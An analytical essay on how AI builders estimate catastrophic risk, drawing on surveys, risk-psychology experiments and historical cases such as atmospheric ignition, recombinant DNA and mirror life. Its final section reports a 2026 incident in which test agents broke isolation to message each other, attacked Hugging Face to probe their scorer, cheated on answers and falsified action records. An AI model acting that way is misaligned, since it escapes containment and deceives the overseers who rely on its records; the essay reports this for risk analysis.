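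About 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Someone can agree with this while thinking the risk is small, so the figure doesn't measure how likely respondents think a catastrophe is. About 43% also agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. They may have meant that a small risk deserves some attention but less publicity than it gets.

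Field also asked how well people knew various technical terms. The least concerned tended to be the least familiar with AI safety concepts. About 63% of all respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. The most concerned were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning.

This doesn't mean that working on AI makes people calm, because Field tested knowledge of machine learning with terms such as logistic regression, a basic statistical method that people can know without having trained a frontier model. Learning about safety concepts could also make people worry, or worry could lead them to read about safety. Field recruited most of his safety researchers through a fellowship on AI safety, which would strengthen the link between worry and familiarity with safety concepts whether or not the reading had changed anyone's mind.

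In the AI Impacts survey, respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability as everyone else. This makes it less likely that knowing the arguments strongly affects people's estimates. Perhaps it has more effect on how much attention they think the risk deserves.

Industry professionals in Field's survey were the most inclined to agree that people overstate the risks, averaging 3.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. This fits the idea that familiarity reduces fear. However, the survey could have included at most about 18 industry professionals and 10 safety researchers, and working in industry doesn't mean working at a frontier company.

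### What builders say themselves

Surveys of AI researchers mostly miss builders. AI Impacts finds its respondents through publications, and frontier companies have been publishing less in the venues it searches. AI Impacts acknowledges in its 2024 report that these companies' staff are probably underrepresented.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, some from universities and others from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, although AI systems could not yet improve themselves in this way. The company researchers, who were closest to frontier models, were less sceptical than the academics that it would lead to explosive growth, though the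 sample was small.

That might reflect better information, or a belief that led them to join the companies. O'Donovan and colleagues mention another possibility from the sociology of technology. People closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed. A builder who has seen many experiments go wrong may give 10% because she can't confidently give a lower figure.

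Company leaders have signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, but it contains no estimate of that risk. The one-sentence statement says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. NDTV names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind among the signatories. The statement doesn't specify future systems or a time period, and people who put the risk anywhere from 1% to 90% could sign it in good faith.

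Individuals have published more specific estimates, and the table adds several to those of Hubinger, Amodei and Christiano. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports Marcus Williams of OpenAI's estimate, and Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that of Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at both companies, gave his own in an essay for Time.

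| Person | What the estimate is of | Deadline | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None stated | More than 10% |
| Amodei, Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | None stated | 25% |
| Nanda, Google DeepMind | Human extinction | None stated | None stated | At least 10% |
| Williams, OpenAI | Human extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |
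| Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Everyone dies | None stated | None stated | About 50% |
| Christiano, formerly OpenAI | AI takeover | None stated | People build AI as fast and as easily as they could | Near 50% |

Averaging these numbers would be misleading because Williams's 70% applies only if governments and companies do nothing to slow down. If he thought a slowdown had a 50% chance of happening and would cut the risk to 10%, his overall estimate would be 40%.

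In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) names the future system most clearly, blaming the possible deaths on "smarter-than-human AI systems". Hubinger also fears a future system, superintelligence. The short published versions of Amodei's, Nanda's and Williams's estimates don't identify a system, although Amodei has defined one elsewhere.

The future-systems reply is weaker when the feared system is expected soon. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano now sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Systems that could cause this so soon may already be in training, and may differ from present ones mainly in degree. Williams's three-year timeframe is not much longer. Familiarity with present models should be at least somewhat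 relevant to these estimates, though it could be a reason for fear as easily as for calm.

### Builders who disagree or say nothing

Most of the people in the table don't represent builders well. Hubinger works on safety, and Irving and Christiano have left the companies where they developed AI. Nanda, who calls his own figure absurdly high, says he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. Only Amodei runs a frontier company. The Portfolio article mentions a panel of AI experts whose median member expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, so the views of those heads shouldn't be treated as the field's.

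Irving and Nanda gave their estimates in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit. It recorded 22 interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and has published 12. Palisade acknowledges that the sample isn't representative, because it approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. Only one of the 12 had worked at Anthropic, and he has left. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

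Coxon made a much broader claim when he resigned. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that AI's builders sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He may well have heard this often at work, but he didn't say how many people he meant, and "could" fits almost any probability above zero.

Some builders disagree. Field notes that Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, considers the probability of an existential catastrophe effectively zero. Nobody has counted how many others share his view, and people who aren't worried have little reason to announce it and are unlikely to make the news.

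The frontier companies employ thousands of people, and at most a few dozen have given a public estimate. Some of the others may have no opinion, and some may be keeping quiet to protect their jobs. The silent employees could be much calmer than the people who speak publicly, or just as afraid if Coxon is right about what he hears in private.

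## Experiments on judging hazards known only from description

Builders learn about present models by using them, and about future ones from essays, forecasts and arguments with colleagues. Psychologists call these learning from experience and learning from description, and have compared the two for more than twenty years, mostly with small gambles. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, describe both as "powerful but imperfect" ways to learn.

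### Reading about a gamble and sampling it

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Haifa, Israel, choices between pairs of options. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities on a screen. The other half had to learn about the options by pressing two buttons. Each press drew an outcome at random, and these students could press as often as they liked before choosing an option to play for real money.

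In one choice, students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. Each point was worth two cents. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, so the certain loss is slightly better. Among students who read the description, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who sampled.

| Certain option | Gamble | Rare outcome | Gambled after reading | Gambled after sampling |
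|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| Win 3 | 10% chance of winning 32 | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| Win 3 | 80% chance of winning 4 | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| Lose 3 | 80% chance of losing 4 | Losing nothing | 72% | 44% |

The students who sampled chose as if rare outcomes, good or bad, mattered less than their probability warranted. The percentages are rough because only 25 students in each group faced any one choice, but the two groups differed significantly on five of the six choices.

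It's harder to show that the readers made the opposite mistake, because in the first row most of them chose the option that was better on average. The last row is better evidence. There, 72% took a gamble that was worse on average, as if the 20% chance of losing nothing counted for more than 20%.

Small samples explain much of the students' behaviour. They typically drew only 15 times across both options, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the first choice, all 12 students who had seen the big loss less often than expected took the gamble, but only six of the other 13 did. Recent draws also seemed to count for more, since the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices and the first half predicted 59%.

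### How much comes from small samples

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. On one common measure, choices made from description and from experience differed by about 10 percentage points on average. The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain and almost disappeared when both were risky.

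Small samples were the largest cause of the gap. In 36% of cases, people stopped sampling before they had seen every possible outcome. But in experiments designed to reduce or remove this problem, for example by making everyone draw 100 times, Wulff and colleagues still found an average gap of 14.8 points, with results ranging from 3.5 to 26.1. Recency may explain part of the remaining gap, although only 10 of the 21 studies that looked for it found it.

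The same arithmetic applies to testing AI. Suppose a model fails dangerously in 1% of trials, and each engineer watches 100 independent trials. The chance that an engineer sees no failures is:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

About 37% of the engineers see no failures, another 37% see exactly one, and 26% see two or more. The average is one failure per engineer, but more engineers fall below that average than above it.

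An engineer who has seen no failures shouldn't conclude that the failure rate is zero. If she first considered every rate equally likely, her estimate after 100 trials without a failure should be 1 in 102, or about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, she would need 299 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and about 3,000 if it were 0.1%.

A frontier company can run far more trials than that, and its staff can share the results. Small samples therefore explain an ordinary user's calm better than a builder's, at least for failures that happen 1% of the time. But even many tests of a present model don't sample the behavior of a future one.

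### What people choose and what they estimate

AI builders often learn about AI from both description and experience, since they hear warnings about it and also work with it every day. When people have both, experience can outweigh description. For example, when people choose repeatedly between losing 1 point for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, they tend to choose the certain loss at first. After seeing the results of fewer than five rounds, they come to prefer the gamble.

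In these experiments, Hertwig and colleagues infer from people's choices how much weight they give a rare event. That weight may differ from the probability people would state, and catastrophe estimates are stated probabilities. A builder could therefore keep putting the risk of catastrophe at 10% for years while acting more and more as if it were 2%.

The difference between choices and estimates also limits how far the gambles can support the strong rescue, which holds that builders overrate the danger of future AI because it is new and dreaded. The researchers told the students that they had a 10% chance of losing 32 points, and the students may have given that 10% too much weight when choosing. A builder has to estimate the probability herself, and these experiments don't test whether her estimate is too high.

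### Why experience leaves people calm about slow dangers

Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, asks why most of the public is less worried about global warming than climate scientists are. She argues that people are more likely to feel at risk after suffering harm themselves, usually more than once, than after reading an expert's statistics.

When Weber was writing, most people had little direct experience of global warming, because serious harm from it was still rare in many regions. People judge by what has happened to them recently, which usually doesn't include a rare disaster, so they can be too calm for years. When a disaster does happen, they tend to overreact for a while.

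Calm that comes from experience isn't always a mistake, however. Weber gives the example of a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. Some parents who read this figure decide against vaccination, while doctors who know the same figure strongly favour it. A doctor who had vaccinated 5,000 children would have about a 70% chance of never having seen the vaccine cause a seizure. Doctors may therefore give seizures less weight than parents do, but few people would say the doctors are the ones who are mistaken. Weber acknowledges that doctors also have public health to consider, so experience may not fully explain the disagreement.

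She also repeats the claim that daily exposure to a risk makes it seem smaller, and uses it to explain why technical experts worry less about nuclear power than the public does. But the 1978 rating study she cites for this surveyed only lay people.

Climate scientists are perhaps a better comparison for worried builders, since they are close to their subject and more alarmed than the public. Weber suggests that they have seen the effects of climate change in places such as the Arctic, have better information, and rely more on analysis and models because of their training. Builders have not seen superintelligence do anything, but many have technical training and may take a long argument about future AI more seriously than most people would.

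Weber's view that statistics seldom alarm people seems to conflict with the finding that people give too much weight to rare events they read about. She notes that people sometimes completely ignore small risks described to them, for instance by not buying subsidized flood insurance. She suggests, as a hypothesis for others to test, that whether people ignore or overweight such a risk depends on how much they dread the hazard and how unknown its risks seem. If she is right, people would probably overweight the risk of a superintelligence described to them, because they would dread it.

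But Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group, report that warnings about extinction have not led to sustained public action. Concern rises more when messages are about nearer harms, such as lost jobs. This is evidence about which messages engage people, but someone could think extinction quite likely and still do nothing about it.

### Imagining and unpacking a catastrophe

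Forecasts of AI disaster are often detailed stories, and picturing an event can make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming presidential election. Those who imagined a Carter victory were more likely to predict one, and those who imagined a Ford victory were more confident that Ford would win. To explain this, Carroll proposed that people judge an event more likely when they can imagine it easily.

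Later researchers found a similar effect for illness. People who imagined having the symptoms of a disease thought they were more likely to catch it than people who only read about the symptoms did. Other work suggests that imagining an event repeatedly strengthens the effect. These studies support the general idea, but they aren't direct replications of Carroll's experiment because they used different events. Both candidates also had a realistic chance of winning in 1976, so a small shift in people's predictions about that race doesn't show whether a vivid story could raise someone's estimate of the chance of human extinction from 1% to 10%.

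By the same reasoning, people may underrate a catastrophe that is hard to imagine. A builder who has read many stories about an AI takeover can easily picture one, but may struggle to picture a disaster nobody has written about.

Repetition may matter even without a story. Davies and Roy-Stang link the influence of repeated headlines about doom to the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe a statement more after hearing it several times. They point out that companies' repeated assurances of safety could work the same way. Staff at an AI company may often hear both the headlines and the assurances.

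A related effect comes from unpacking, which means dividing an event into several possibilities and asking about each one. The answers often add up to more than the probability people would give the event as a whole. For example, someone might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%. Asked separately, she might give 3% to a takeover, 2% to an engineered pandemic, 2% to a war started by AI and 1% to anything else, for a total of 8%.

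Similarly, students and mechanics in the fault-tree experiment gave too little probability to causes that the diagram left out. Researchers have also found unpacking effects in intelligence analysts, including some using a structured method meant to improve their judgement. The effect therefore seems to hold for people whose work involves diagnosing faults or weighing uncertain evidence.

But the experiments don't show that 8% is a worse estimate than 5%. Listing the possibilities may remind someone of dangers she had overlooked, as the full diagram did for the students, or it may encourage her to give a percentage point or two to anything on the list. Listing the possibilities in this example also tends to raise the total rather than lower it, because any one of them would be enough, whereas Carlsmith's six claims all have to be true.

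### Distance in time

Future AI is also some way off, and construal level theory, which is influential, holds that people think about distant events more abstractly. In Weber's example, people think of a conference two years away as an invitation to give a paper, but by the weekend before, they think of it as a trip to make on Monday. She argues that abstract events arouse less emotion, which would help explain why coastal flooding in 30 or 50 years doesn't frighten people. If this is right, the distance of future AI should make it less frightening, which is the opposite of what the strong rescue requires.

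*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and Ask, 2026) reports the largest test of the theory, a replication with 11,775 participants from 27 countries and regions. The replication tested four kinds of distance and found only "limited evidence" for the theory. A summary posted online by nicebread (2026) gives an effect of 0.08 standard deviations for distance in time, compared with 0.92 in the original study.

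An effect of 0.92 would mean that the average person considering the distant event thought more abstractly than about 82% of those considering the near one. With an effect of 0.08, the figure is only 53%, barely above the 50% expected if distance made no difference. Defenders of the theory reply that many participants weren't paying attention, and that other large, preregistered studies support it.

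The replication measured how abstractly people think, not how afraid they are. Even if the original effect were real, anyone using it to criticize or defend builders' estimates would still have to show that thinking abstractly about AI makes people judge catastrophe less likely. For now, I wouldn't use distance in time to adjust anyone's estimate in either direction.

### Whether warnings about the future crowd out present harms

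Weber also suggests that people may have a limited capacity for worry. In a study of Argentine farmers, a forecast of bad weather made them more worried about the climate and less worried about politics, although the political situation had not changed. Critics of warnings about superintelligence similarly fear that these warnings will make people stop caring about the harm AI already does.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this with the three American and British experiments mentioned earlier. They ran the experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated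 what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

The warnings about existential risk made participants think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the warnings rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of a limited pool of worry in these experiments, though one may exist.

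The increase of about a quarter of a point shows that a few minutes of reading can affect how people see future AI, but not that the readers ended up too afraid. Some may have learned about an argument they hadn't considered, and nobody knows what the correct rating is. The effect of five headlines is also a poor guide to how years of reading and debate affect AI builders.

Participants rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones but about equal in impact. This is strange if they took the question literally, since human extinction would be far worse than biased decisions. They may have found extinction too remote to take seriously, or a ten-point scale may be too short to express the difference.

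In the third experiment, the same people rated both kinds of risk, which comes close to asking them about present and future AI. But they rated likelihood over the next ten years in both cases, and the two kinds of risk are different harms. Someone could worry more about misinformation than extinction whichever AI system she had in mind. None of the experiments consulted here had the same people judge the same harm from both present and future AI, so they don't test whether calm about one carries over to the other.

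### Errors in both directions

The engineer from the earlier example put the risk from present systems at 0.1%, the chance that someone builds far more capable AI at 60%, and the chance of catastrophe in that case at 10%. Her total was 6.1%. Suppose that a long run of uneventful work has made her too calm about present systems, and that the evidence supports 0.5%. Suppose also that vivid stories have made her too afraid of future ones, and that the evidence supports 5%. A better total would then be:

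0.5% + (60% × 5%) = 3.5%

Her estimate is too high, even though she is too calm about the systems she knows. But she may instead have overlooked several ways future AI could go wrong. If the evidence supports 20% for future systems, the better total is 12.5%, and her estimate is about half that.

Nearly all of the difference comes from future systems, which she knows only from description. The experiments give reasons why her 10% could be too high or too low, but they can't determine which applies to her. She could test herself. If her figure falls sharply after an hour of imagining in detail how things might go well, some of it probably came from how easily she could picture disaster. If it rises when she lists the ways things could go wrong, she should check whether the list contains a danger she had missed or only splits dangers she had already counted into more items, each with its own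 percentage.

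## Earlier cases of scientists who feared what they had not yet built

An engineer who puts the risk from future AI at 10% can check her reasoning, but she can't yet compare the figure with what happens. Scientists have been in that position before, and some eventually found out whether they had been right to worry. In the three cases below, people who knew the techniques of their day very well feared what those techniques might produce next.

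### The bomb and the atmosphere

The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, knew a great deal about how atomic nuclei react, but no one had ever set off a nuclear explosion. Some feared that the heat of the first one would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that would make more nuclei fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leading scientists, worried about this for a time. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes one reaction, that this would be "the ultimate catastrophe" and that life under the Nazis would be better than running the risk.

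For the fire to spread, each newly heated region of air would have to gain energy from fusion faster than it lost energy. Hot air loses energy mainly as radiation, which escapes easily because air is so transparent. The danger therefore depended on two rates, and physicists could estimate both. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical work, recalled in a 1991 interview that Edward Teller had given the problem to Emil Konopinski, whose work "put the question really at rest". (A Physics Forums user called undefined314 quotes the interview.)

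Three of the project's scientists wrote up the calculation in 1946. Where they were unsure of a quantity, such as how readily nitrogen nuclei react, they deliberately assumed a dangerous value. Even so, Inside Science reports, the energy losses always exceeded the gains.

They wrote this a year after the first test, which took place in July 1945, so it may not match the wartime reasoning exactly. They also conceded that the air might burn in some less simple way, and recommended further work. People were still joking about the idea a few minutes before the test. But James Conant, one of the programme's senior administrators, saw a bigger and longer flash than he had expected, and for a moment he thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

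After the war, some of the fear came from people further from the subject. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who studied high pressures and admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, worried in 1946 that an underwater test might ignite the sea. H. C. Dudley, a radiation physicist, revived the question in 1975, and Bethe was among those who rebutted him. In 1979 two weapons scientists calculated that igniting an ocean would require about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the real oceans contain, and a 20-million-megaton bomb.

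The people who knew most about nuclear reactions were rightly calmer than Bridgman and Dudley. They understood the relevant physics well enough to check whether the fear was justified, and other physicists could check their work. They hadn't grown calm by getting used to atomic bombs, since they did the first calculations before any existed.

The first atomic test may have reduced later fears by making the next step a little less unfamiliar. In October 1945 Teller wrote that he saw no chance of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere, and that the risk had been greater at the first test because the conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts.

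### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, molecular biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and have bacteria copy it. They often used *E. coli*, a gut bacterium that laboratories already knew well, but they feared a bacterium that nobody had made yet. One worry, according to The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?*, was that harmful genes might turn *E. coli* into a carrier of cancer.

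Some of the leading experimenters raised the alarm themselves. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences published a letter calling for a voluntary pause in certain experiments, and researchers widely observed it. In February 1975 an international group met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether the pause should end.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) records what the participants agreed. They disagreed about the size of the risks, but few if any thought there were none. They decided that most of the work should resume, with containment matched to the estimated risk. At the lowest of four levels, researchers would wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench. At the highest, they would work behind air locks, shower before leaving, and use bacteria bred to survive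 poorly outside the laboratory. The participants wanted some experiments postponed, including those that copied DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

Berg and colleagues urged caution because little was known about how long laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab, and even less about whether foreign DNA would help or hinder them. They also pointed out that the molecular biologists who might construct these molecules did not generally do the experiments that could answer such questions. These biologists would need help from specialists in infection and microbial ecology.

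The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them in 1978, as experiments accumulated without the feared harm. The participants at Asilomar had wanted the strictest protection at the start, but recognized that experience might show many of the hazards to be less serious or less likely than they suspected.

Recombinant DNA is therefore an example of fear falling with experience. The experience was relevant because biologists were handling the sort of organism they had worried about, in small amounts and behind barriers. The nuclear physicists had only their calculations before the first test.

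### What vivid scenarios did to the debate

Slovic and colleagues used this case in 1980 to illustrate how merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence. They wrote that leaders of the field "quickly regretted" telling the public about remote risks of contamination. They quoted a 1978 account by Rosenberg, in which people first praised the scientists for their sense of responsibility. Then the scariest scenarios got the most publicity, many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical, and critics eventually vilified the scientists whose restraint had started the debate.

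That explains the public's fear better than the scientists' fear, because the scientists were worried before the publicity began. Vivid scenarios may still have alarmed them, though Slovic and colleagues note that experts can also overlook dangers that don't come easily to mind. In 1980 the safe record was only a few years old, so it could not show by itself how remote the risks were.

### Were the biologists wrong, or just careful?

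A long run without accidents could mean there was never much danger or that the precautions worked. Some invented numbers show why these explanations are hard to tell apart.

Suppose a biologist in 1975 thinks there is a 20% chance that the fear is justified. If it is, ten years of careless work would have a 90% chance of causing serious harm, but ten years of careful work only a 10% chance. If the fear is unjustified, no harm follows either way. After ten careful years without harm, her estimate should be:

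(20% × 90%) / (20% × 90% + 80% × 100%) ≈ 18%

She has learned almost nothing, because the precautions would probably have prevented an accident even if the danger was real. If everyone then becomes careless and another ten years pass without harm, her estimate should drop to about 2%, because a real danger would probably have caused an accident in that time.

The NIH actually relaxed its rules in stages and kept treating some experiments more strictly than others. Even so, the continued safety of ordinary recombinant work under looser rules is much better evidence of low risk than the first few years under strict ones. It is weaker evidence about the most dangerous experiments, which far fewer people have done and which have kept more of their safeguards.

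So the fear was probably too high for most of the work, but the biologists were not necessarily unreasonable in 1975. They said what they didn't know, asked for research on it, and planned to change the rules as the answers came in. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* describes the meeting's guidelines as the model for the NIH's current ones, but notes that people still disagree about the meeting's wider lessons.

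### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and most of its key sugars are right-handed. Chemists have made mirror-image versions of these molecules for decades, partly because the body is slow to break them down. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid, according to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by scientists in Singapore.

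Nobody has made a living thing out of mirror-image molecules. Some researchers had wanted to, out of curiosity and because mirror bacteria might produce useful drugs. But in December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create such bacteria. Two of the 38 wrote in *Think Global Health* that some of the group had spent years working toward the technology.

The 38 scientists feared that immune systems would struggle to recognize mirror bacteria, and that the viruses and amoebae that keep ordinary bacteria in check would struggle to attack them. The bacteria might then spread like an invasive species and cause fatal infections in people, animals and possibly plants. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), the scientists said they had been "initially skeptical" that the risks were major but had become "deeply concerned".

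*Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, an article in The Scientist, reports that the enthusiasm faded as synthetic biologists discussed their plans with scientists in other fields. Mirror bacteria still did not exist, so the biologists had no new experience of them, but they had learned about the risk. The biologists at Asilomar had similarly known that they needed help from other specialists.

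Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks* at a National Academies workshop, traced the argument to a 1992 letter in *Science* warning that mirror life would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life. The warning had been available to specialists for more than thirty years, and some still treated making a mirror organism as a goal. Expertise in mirror molecules evidently didn't by itself make people afraid or calm.

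A general dislike of new science is unlikely to explain the warning. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, signatories describe themselves as "passionate defenders" of curiosity-driven research and say that they rarely call for bans. These self-descriptions may be flattering, but some signatories did give up a long-held research aim. The two writers in Think Global Health knew of no scientist who still had the long-term goal of creating mirror life.

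Worried AI builders have mostly kept building, but they aren't necessarily less sincere than the scientists who feared mirror bacteria, because their situations differ. Mirror bacteria would offer few benefits that mirror molecules can't provide, and no company is about to lose its market to a competitor with better mirror bacteria. An AI builder who expects enormous benefits, or expects competitors to continue anyway, could be just as afraid and still carry on.

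### The response up to October 2026

In February 2025 scientists returned to Asilomar to discuss mirror life. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers then joined the two authors in signing a statement that nobody should create it unless future research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. Governments and international bodies took up the subject the following year. In March 2026 *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called the risks "extraordinarily high" and recommended setting clear limits well before anyone could create such an organism. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium.

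The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, counts the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous research and bars federal funding for it. Stopping privately funded work would take further legislation. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) advise American policymakers to start on laws and treaties now because these take so long. The National University of Singapore co-hosted another international conference at the end of September, but there is still no binding global ban.

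Most of the remaining disagreement is about timing and where research should stop. John Glass, a synthetic biologist, told *Nature* that "pretty much everybody agrees" mirror life would be bad, according to Smithsonian magazine. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, says in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that a mirror organism is far beyond present science. In his own commentary, *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (2025), he calls for an urgent effort to bridge the different views. The 2024 group thought the capability was at least ten years away. The Singapore scientists suspect there may be less time, citing recent progress with synthetic cells and Amodei's argument that powerful AI could speed up the work.

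Nobody knows whether the 38 are right. An article in The Straits Times acknowledges that many of the risks are extrapolations from existing biology, and that nobody can confirm some of the most important ones without creating the organism, which is what the 38 want to prevent.

### Why these cases are easy to remember

These cases are weak evidence about whether fears of future AI are justified, because there are only a handful of them and people remember them because they make good stories. A critic could argue that the catastrophe never came in the two older cases, so the fear of future AI will probably pass too, and someone who trusts the builders could reply that leading scientists have repeatedly seen dangers in their own work before anyone else did.

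Suppose that over a century scientists developed 200 risky technologies and seriously feared the next step in ten of them, and that three of those ten cases became famous. The famous cases show that experts can fear the next step, but someone who knew only those three couldn't tell that such fear arose with just 5% of the technologies. To find out how often experts fear the next step, and how often they are right, a researcher would need a list of technologies chosen without regard to whether anyone had raised an alarm.

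Such a list would include cases where experts were wrongly calm. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Teton Dam, which collapsed in 1976. A congressional committee blamed the engineers' unwarranted confidence that they had solved the serious problems that came up during construction. About one new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir first filled, yet engineers typically didn't calculate the chance of this. If the engineers' experience with existing dams made them too relaxed about a new one, the case counts against trusting calm experts.

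The list would also include scientists who worried for a few weeks, found a mistake in their reasoning and told nobody. Surveys, such as those of nanotechnology scientists, partly avoid this problem because they include people whose views were never reported.

If the first atomic bomb had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would have survived to record it. Any history of extinction fears will therefore contain only fears that did not come true, however large the risks were at the time. For this reason, our survival is weak evidence that the physicists were safe to go ahead, and their calculation is much better evidence.

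### What could settle the matter in advance

The physicists could calculate the risk to the atmosphere because air and radiation follow well-understood laws. AI builders have no comparable equations for predicting what a superintelligence would do. A fear that has lasted because nobody can do the calculation has not been tested by one, and the atmospheric case gives no reason to expect such a fear to disappear by any particular time.

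Recombinant DNA is a more useful comparison, because developers can also test AI in stages, starting with tight controls and loosening them as evidence builds up. But the biologists could work with weakened bacteria and small cultures, and bacteria don't look for ways to escape. In July 2026, a model broke out of its containment during an OpenAI test. A more capable system might also behave well under test and differently afterwards, which would make a safe record less reassuring than it was for *E. coli*.

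Scientists can study mirror molecules safely, but the molecules can't reproduce, and mirror organisms are feared because they could. Finding the molecules harmless would therefore not show whether an organism would be. Studying present AI models has the same limitation if the danger depends on abilities they lack, but builders could learn a good deal from how those models behave if the danger grows gradually from what they already do.

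## What today's AI systems tell builders about future ones

The future-systems reply depends on a wide gap between present and future AI, and Amodei (2026) thinks that gap has narrowed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argues that slowing down to make the models of 2023 safe would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria, because those models could not act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong with it.

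### The incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and intended to keep them isolated from one another.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave each other messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

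The agents had already found a way to get the correct answers by cheating. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they got the answers, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained small falsifications.

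The Hugging Face incident had some fairly ordinary causes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The company had not switched on the safeguards it uses for customers. When it later ran similar tests with ChatGPT's normal setup, the models' tendency to break into computer infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but the original tests had no such monitoring.

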